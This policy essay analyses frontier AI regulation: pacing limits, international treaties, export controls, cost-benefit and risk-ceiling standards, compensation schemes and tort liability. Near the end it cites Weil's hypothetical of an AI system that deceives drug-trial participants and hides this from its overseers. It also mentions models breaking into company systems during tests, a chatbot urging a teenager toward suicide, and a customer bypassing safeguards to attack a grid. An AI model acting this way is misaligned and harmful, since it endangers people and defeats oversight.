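Trump's main objection to limits on the pace of development is that China would catch up. Raus (2026) expects Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to keep developing AI whatever Congress does, which would leave America with weaker defences against cyberattacks (*It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

This is a serious objection to a ban, but a waiting period would erode the American lead less than the argument suggests. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, stretching a 120-day generation to 150 days would mean that American developers achieve in a year what used to take 292 days. The lead would shrink by 73 days a year and last between two and a half and five years. At the maximum of 180 days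 per generation, it would shrink by about 122 days a year and last one and a half to three years. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on distilling American models, because slowing the frontier would slow them as well. It would disappear sooner if Chinese laboratories began to automate their own research while American ones waited.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does and notes that the United States has other ways to hold China back. There is also a rivalry at home that only a law can deal with. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits alone may lose its place. Google released four frontier models in the weeks before Anthropic announced its delay.

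Some critics see the plan as protection for the companies already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video startup, complains that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. Anthropic does have an interest here. It had just gone public, and its shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the essay, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Whether a wait protects incumbents depends on which models it covers. A wait for models significantly better than any competitor's slows only the leader and helps challengers catch up, while a wait for models better than the company's own last one slows challengers too. A licensing department of the kind Sanders and Casar propose is more likely to favour large companies, because approval takes staff and money that a startup lacks.

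Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who would exercise that power. This is a little unfair, since Amodei asks for a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and his company had been the target of the June export-control letter. A fixed wait leaves officials less discretion than a licence does, because its length is set in advance. Officials regain much of that discretion if an agency can extend the wait "substantially". Congress could set a maximum extension and require the agency to publish its reasons.

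Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI outright, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

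Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, a pause would delay AI's great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi complains that Amodei gives no reason for the last belief. Amodei has also not said whether he would want a pause that every country observed.

The proposed 60-day wait looks too short even to gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. At the maximum loss of 122 days a year, it would take three years to gain one, and at half speed it would take five. It would work faster if self-improvement sharply shortened the normal cycle. Otherwise the agency would have to lengthen the wait, and the objection about China matters more as the wait gets longer. A waiting period is still worth having as a start, partly because companies and officials would learn how to run one, but a slowdown long enough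 to satisfy Lifland would require other countries to join.

### What an agreement between countries would need

Governments would first have to agree on a limit, then on how to check compliance and respond to violations.

A limit and the means of checking compliance with it depend on each other. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to check them. Limits on AI also differ in whether countries can check compliance without inspections.

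A large training run is hard to hide. An advanced chip rated at 10^15 operations a second might average 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. Over 90 days it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations needs around 32,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a town. Few companies can make such chips, so governments could trace them from the factory, check the totals against power use and satellite images of data centres, and send inspectors to count the chips.

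A waiting period is harder for other countries to verify than a limit on computing power, because satellites cannot show whether a model is designing its successor or doing a customer's accounts. Foreign inspectors would need to see logs of what the model did. These logs are among a company's most valuable secrets and, where armed forces use the model, among a government's too. An agreement between countries that distrust each other should therefore begin with limits on computing power, even though a waiting period may be the better rule at home.

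A limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved, like the compute thresholds in national laws, so a treaty would need a body that could lower the limit without a new round of ratification. The limit would also not cover research that uses few chips.

Penalties for violations are the least developed part of a treaty on AI development. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can report violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto there and would block any attempt to punish them over AI. Realistically, the other countries could cut off a violator's supply of chips or resume their own development, but resuming development would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop. Early detection therefore matters more than harsh penalties, because it leaves time to settle a dispute before any country gains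 much by cheating.

### Proposals for treaties and institutions

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold for a frontier model, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also move any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored sites. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so owners of smaller clusters could do little harm quickly. Members would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. This ban is the weakest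 part of the draft, because a few people can do such research with notebooks and a small computer. The paper acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

The deals that the AI Futures Project would accept include this draft and its own Plan A, an international slowdown that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe in *AI 2040*. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Pausing before negotiations would show China that the United States was serious, but it would also give up something the United States could have traded, and China might use the time to keep developing AI.

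Other proposals would create an institution before governments agree on a limit. Altman has called for a global body comparable to the IAEA, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. Such a body could coordinate countries and respond as risks change. But IAEA inspectors check declared quantities of uranium and plutonium against known limits, and an AI agency would have nothing comparable to check until governments chose a limit. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that emphasized sharing the technology with poorer countries more than restraining it. Khanna calls for a narrower agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which may be the easiest to negotiate because neither side would have to stop anything.

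### Where talks stand

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House encouraged further cooperation. The hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, weeks before they concluded the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty.

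Further agreement looks distant. In the same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to deny China chips while cooperating with it on safety.

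The United Nations has so far concentrated on advice and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can bind a government. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September technology executives urged the UN to act. A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments now seem certain to miss. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI legally binds countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no limit on capability.

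### Controls on exports of chips and AI technology

Without an agreement, the United States relies on export controls to keep its lead. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. The policy has been inconsistent, and in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds.

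Amodei wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to stop Chinese users from renting American chips remotely. He backs three bills, according to thezvi. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment and press allies to do the same. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over chip sales, much as it has over arms sales. A bipartisan Senate version went to the banking committee in April (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

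Export controls on AI chips can make a treaty more or less likely. Chips that report their location would help treaty inspectors as well as customs officers, and a country that depends on foreign chips has more to lose by breaking an agreement. But under a complete embargo, the United States can no longer threaten to cut off China's supply, although it could still offer to ease the embargo as a reward. An embargo also gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, whose output foreign inspectors would find harder to trace.

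On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already published in open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

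The Chinese draft is clearer about remote access than the American rules behind the June letter to Anthropic. Chinese companies publish the best open models, so the draft could also give a licensing office in Beijing influence over which weights the rest of the world can download. Neither country's export rules limit what its companies may build at home.

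## Weighing benefits against risks and sharing the gains

A law that slows or stops a model also delays or prevents its benefits. The FRONTIER Act, as pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would treat safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. The licensed verifiers (IVOs) that assess very large developers would apply this standard.

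The bill gives no formula. The natural reading is that the assessor multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The model passes if

sum of (probability × size) over the benefits > sum of (probability × size) over the catastrophes.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an IVO assesses one year's use of a new model. It estimates a 90 percent chance that the model saves working time worth $5 billion and a 5 percent chance that it leads to a medical discovery worth $10 billion. The expected benefit is $4.5 billion + $0.5 billion = $5 billion. The IVO also fears an engineered pandemic that would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion.

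Most users could get nearly the same help from existing models, so only $500 million of the benefit is new.

| Chance of catastrophe in the year | Expected harm | Counting all $5 billion of benefits | Counting only the $500 million added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | Pass | Pass |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Pass | Fail |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Fail | Fail |

The conclusion changes at a probability of 1 in 2,000 if all the benefits count, and at 1 in 20,000 if only the additional benefits count.

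The bill does not say which benefits to count, so every kind counts. The risks it counts exclude lost jobs, incidents too small to be catastrophic, and information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The bill has no matching exclusion for benefits that are already available elsewhere, so a developer could take credit for spreadsheet help that any older model also gives.

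A test that counts all of a model's benefits, including those other models already provide, goes wrong when there are many models. Suppose ten companies each release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Assessed alone, each model passes, with $5 billion of benefits against $1 billion of expected harm. But the first model brings $5 billion of benefits and the other nine add only $500 million each, for a total of $9.5 billion. Together, the ten models create about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, or $10 billion of expected harm, which exceeds their combined benefits.

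Developers often count only the risk a model adds, or marginal risk. This is fair if they also count only the added benefits, but they disagree about what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among the baselines in use, and warns that total risk can rise unnoticed as the baseline shifts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if companies may include the risk they expect from rivals in the baseline, each can be reckless because it expects the others to be.

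### Where the sum breaks down

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from past cases, because there are none. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might attack. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. This makes it harder to aim for a convenient total, but errors in the estimates multiply. With five steps at 10 percent each, the chance of an attack succeeding is 1 in 100,000. At 20 percent each, it is 1 in 3,125. If only added benefits are counted, the model passes on the first estimate and fails on the second, and few experts could say which percentage was right.

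More extreme harms can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the IVO also includes a one-in-a-million chance that the model leads to the death of all 8 billion people, the expected harm rises by $80 billion and the model fails, whatever the other figures. At one in a billion, the expected harm rises by only $80 million. The decision then depends almost entirely on a probability for which there is hardly any evidence. A developer can shift the result in the model's favor in the same way, by adding a 1 percent chance of a cure worth $10 trillion.

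The sum also doesn't account for who gains and who is at risk. The $5 billion might go mostly to office workers and shareholders in rich countries, while a pandemic would kill the most people where hospitals are weakest. An assessor could give more weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer people. The Biden administration added such weights to American guidance on cost-benefit analysis, but the Trump administration soon revoked that guidance. The economist Kip Viscusi, who criticised the weights, thinks a centrist Democratic administration would probably have dropped them too.

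Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves weighing benefits against risks to companies with a strong incentive to release. This objection is largely right. An IVO would check the company's judgement only in the top tier, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts at roughly five companies, and even those would not need anyone's approval before a release.

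### Fixed ceilings on risk

A risk ceiling is the level above which a risk is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

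*Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) describes American nuclear regulators' numerical risk targets as goals to strive for, not limits. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. A supporting target puts severe damage to a reactor's core at no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors that exactly met this second target would together have about a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident each year, so it matters whether a risk limit applies to each machine or to the whole industry.

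Whose risk the ceiling measures matters just as much. At the worst probability in the table, 1 in 1,000, the model fails the cost-benefit test, yet an average person's chance of dying in the hypothetical pandemic is only 1 in 8 million a year, well under the common ceiling of 1 in a million for an individual. Regulators therefore often set a separate, stricter limit for events that kill many people at once, but they disagree on the level. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues found accepted likelihoods ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

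A ceiling on risk prevents a speculative benefit, such as a possible cure, from offsetting a real danger. The legal scholar Daniel Farber argued similarly that climate policy should limit the likelihood of catastrophe instead of seeking the most efficient outcome. But applying a ceiling requires an estimate of the probability of harm, and there is far less data for estimating this in AI than in aviation. A ceiling also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

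AI developers have mostly avoided saying how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds concern capabilities, in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for somebody making a biological weapon, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because the developer never stated how much risk it would accept. Koessler and colleagues would have companies state a ceiling on risk, use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. This seems the best use of a ceiling while risk estimates are so poor. They add that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the ceiling.

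### Reducing risk as far as practicable

British safety law also requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard often called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A court defined the phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that the court held "reasonably practicable" to be narrower than "physically possible". According to HSE, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

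This duty can require safeguards that the FRONTIER Act's standard does not. For the model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and $5 billion of benefits, a $10 million safeguard that cut the risk tenfold would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $100 million. The developer could leave it out under the bill's standard, since the benefits already outweigh the risk, but would have to install it under ALARP.

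ALARP also works with less precise estimates. That safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and people who disagree about the total risk may well agree on that. Critics call the duty vague and say it encourages excessive caution. The duty also doesn't determine whether to release a model that remains dangerous after every reasonable precaution. Many industries therefore combine it with a ceiling on risk. An activity above the ceiling may not go ahead, and below it the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Congress could do the same, so that the benefits of a model are weighed only if it passes both tests.

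### What frontier rules cost

Good figures on compliance costs are scarce, partly because California's law has been in force for less than a year. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. But that estimate covered products such as hiring software and predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

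King argues that the FRONTIER Act matches burdens to risk, because the vast majority of AI companies would have no duties under it. Fixed costs would still weigh more on the smaller companies it covers. Twenty compliance specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which would be 3 percent of AI spending for a company just over the threshold for "large" and 0.3 percent for one just over the threshold for "very large." A research group in the lowest tier would have only light duties, and the biggest developers already do much of what the higher tiers require.

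The bill's routine duties also wouldn't delay a release for long. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, and IVOs would do their work during development. The American delays in 2026 came from executive action, which held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 for 12 days and made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days. In Europe, Google delayed its Bard chatbot for about two months in 2023 while it addressed the Irish privacy regulator's questions, which were unrelated to frontier rules.

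The bill lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment, so the developer would have to publish another report. Assessing the risks is harder than publishing the report, because users can strip out the safeguards. The standard counts benefits to anyone, including researchers who download the weights for free, so an assessor who looked only at the developer's revenue would undervalue an open model.

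### What delay costs

Rules meant to protect people can also hold back work that saves lives. Intensive care units across Michigan began using a five-step checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, in a programme led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University. The steps, which included washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin, posed little risk, and bloodstream infections fell by about two-thirds over 18 months. In 2007 a federal office ruled that the programme was research on human subjects and had needed fuller ethical review. The researchers had to suspend it and delay extending it to other states until the office let the work go ahead in early 2008, after a public outcry.

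With a powerful model, a delay may prevent a great deal, and the same arithmetic can show when it is worthwhile. If a model brings benefits worth *B* a year, a delay of *d* days loses about *B* × *d*/365. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe of size *H* by more than

(*B* × *d*/365) / *H*.

For the invented model, holding back $500 million a year of added benefits for 90 days costs about $123 million. The delay is worth that cost if it lets the developer cut the chance of the pandemic by more than about 1 in 80,000. If evaluators spend the 90 days waiting for a form, the money is lost without reducing the risk. The formula counts benefits during the delay as permanently lost, which is accurate for a patient who dies in the meantime but less so for a discovery that comes three months later.

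### Legal proposals for sharing the gains

A model can pass a cost-benefit test even if all the profit goes to its owners and other people lose their jobs. Economists call such a change efficient when the winners *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Making the winners compensate the losers takes a separate law, and the American frontier laws contain almost no provisions that require it.

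A public wealth fund would give everyone a stake in the gains from AI. Alaska's fund, established in law in 1976, is financed by oil and other minerals and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an American version that would tax large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. If the companies were worth $10 trillion, the tax on them would raise $250 billion a year, or a little over $900 for each American adult. Supporters like that the payments would grow with AI profits and that nobody has to predict which jobs will disappear. The main drawback is that a government owning much of the AI industry would lose money by regulating it strictly.

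Under a windfall commitment, a company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, with thresholds tied to the size of the world economy. One percent of world output is now more than $1 trillion, so the promise costs little today and would matter only if one company came to dominate. At a hypothetical rate of 20 percent on profit above $1 trillion, a company that made $1.5 trillion would give away $100 billion. Windfall commitments are hard to enforce, and one that a company can renegotiate when the money becomes real is a poor substitute for a tax. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the surplus going to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 percent instead.

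Taxes can share the gains from AI without relying on companies to volunteer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that government take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. This tax would raise more money as use grew, but it would also fall on useful work, such as a hospital using AI to read scans. A tax on profits would discourage such work less, though companies could avoid it more easily by moving profits abroad.

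Access rules share the gains by letting more people use the technology. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Public computing helps universities that can't afford to train large models, but it does little for people who have lost their jobs.

Since 1988, federal law has required most employers with at least 100 staff to give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would also have made companies report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule. Its sponsors split the draft, which also covered workforce programmes, into separate bills, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as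 Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Reporting layoffs would show where help is needed but would not fund it. Congress could fund retraining or replace part of lost wages, as it long did for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. That programme stopped taking new applicants in 2022. It required workers to show that trade had caused their job loss. Proving that AI caused a job loss would often be harder, because a company may cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. Helping anyone who loses a job would remove the need for proof, but it would cost more, and some of the money would go to people whom AI never affected.

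## Liability and insurance for large-scale harm

Tort law lets people claim money from whoever wrongfully injured them or damaged their property. Someone injured by an AI model can sometimes sue under it, though a worker who loses a job to AI rarely can. In the United States, state judges have made most of this law case by case, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute.

Suppose a customer pays for access to a frontier model, bypasses its safeguards and uses it to break into the control systems of an electricity grid. The power fails for a week in January. Sixty people die, and fires and burst pipes destroy $20 billion of property. The police catch the customer, who has only $40,000, so the victims sue the developer.

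### Negligence

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. It is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, according to the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To win a negligence claim, victims would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused their losses.

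Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, so the bereaved families and the owners of burnt houses start from a strong position. A shop that only lost a week's sales usually has no claim, because negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Courts also sometimes find no duty where somebody else's crime caused the harm, though they are less likely to do so when the defendant handled something very dangerous. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

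To prove a breach, victims must identify something that a reasonable developer would have done and this one did not. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring industry standards is powerful evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force for this reason. A developer's own safety framework could also help victims if it promised monitoring that the developer never carried out. But nobody can yet stop every jailbreak, so a successful one does not by itself prove negligence.

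Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, believes victims would lose their case if the developer had taken every known precaution. He writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts do not count leaving a model unbuilt or unreleased as a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a company can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and a jury could reason the same way about a model.

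To prove causation, the victims must show that the attack would not have happened without the model and that the missing precaution would have prevented it. If the customer could have done the same with a competitor's model, they may be unable to show the first. A developer that hosts its model has logs of what the customer asked for, but if it had published the weights, there might be no record that the attacker used its model. The need to prove causation therefore perversely favours the riskier kind of release. Courts sometimes relax the requirement. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

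The developer's other defence is that the customer committed the crime. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the modern trend is for such an "intervening cause" to end liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers will struggle to call cyberattacks unforeseeable when their own frameworks discuss them. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and some have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability bad for society. The grid claim is most likely to fail on this point. In a state that takes the same view of AI, a judge would dismiss the suit before a jury heard anything about the safeguards.

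Suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raise the same issue. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

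### Product liability

Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute defective products. Lawyers often call it strict, but much of it resembles negligence. Under one common test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and victims usually have to show that a safer design was feasible. The grid victims would argue that the model needed better protection against hackers, using much the same evidence as in a negligence claim. The other main test is whether the product was less safe than people could legitimately expect, however careful the maker was. This test suits the family of a teenager whom a chatbot urged to kill himself better than it suits the grid victims, because the public has no settled expectation of how well a model should resist criminals.

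Product liability also requires some kind of commercial distribution. The victims would have to rely on a negligence claim if the attacker had stolen the weights, or if the model had broken into the grid during the developer's own tests, as models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026.

This assumes that a model is a product and not a service, a question most American courts have yet to decide. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a teenager who killed himself after using a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead. Ramakrishnan reads the order as holding that the chatbot is a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court will decide the question in that case.

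In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In these cases, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June on several grounds, including negligence and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026).

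A ruling about social media has encouraged these plaintiffs. On 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child. The companies had invoked the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The judge found that the platforms' design, not their content, caused the harm, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot because its design produces its content.

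Legislators could settle whether product liability applies to AI. The AI LEAD Act, a pending bill in the US Senate, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles, regardless of whether state courts treat software as a product. California has already barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Victims need not prove fault, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once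 the victim has shown that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability, so a customer's crime would be a weaker defence than in America.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. In a European version of the grid case, homeowners could recover their losses but factories could not. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In most countries, a developer can escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is promising for a company whose model had an ability nobody expected. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

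### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off somebody's hand must pay even if the cage was excellent, to use an example from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully. If it applied to the grid victims' case, they would not have to prove a breach of duty, but they would still have to prove causation.

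An American court would probably reject the claim. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. An influential restatement of tort law also excludes any activity in common use, and powerful hacking models may be common within a few years. Legislatures can remove these obstacles. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

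Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a mistake, because developers collect only part of the benefit their models bring. A company that must pay for every break-in its model assists will make the model refuse to look for flaws in software, even though most of the people asking want to fix them. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). But a general subsidy does not change what a developer gains or loses when its model answers a particular question, so Ramakrishnan has the better argument on everyday misuse. His argument is weaker against a rule confined to catastrophes, where a little excess caution does far less damage than the catastrophe would.

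### When the harm is larger than the company

A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected payment is $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would save society twice what it cost, but liability would give the company no reason to buy it.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is worse than negligence in this situation, because a company that will be ruined either way gains nothing from extra care, whereas under negligence it might escape liability by being careful. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. It can choose among three safety programmes:

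| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected bill under strict liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

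The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Under negligence, if courts regard the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it is not liable. The advanced programme then costs the developer $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one, so the developer takes more care than it would under strict liability.

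But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, the developer must spend $200 million to avoid a total expected cost of $60 million, so it will choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability would encourage both the advanced and comprehensive programmes. On his figures, it would secure only the advanced one, unless something besides expected cost, such as the company's reputation, gave the developer enough reason to choose the comprehensive one.

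Liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a record of tests that helps a developer show it was careful also helps victims show it knew of the risk. Lawsuits also deter only people who expect to lose them, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies that most underestimate the risks will release the most. For these reasons, they regard tort law as a supplement to regulation. Ramakrishnan reaches much the same conclusion and calls for outside checks on developers before harm occurs.

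### Weil's remedy

Weil wants tort law to be central to AI governance. Since nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, he would make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages (money paid on top of compensation) in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives another $20 million. Applied to the grid, this approach would make the developer pay heavily when a customer used the same bypass to black out one small town.

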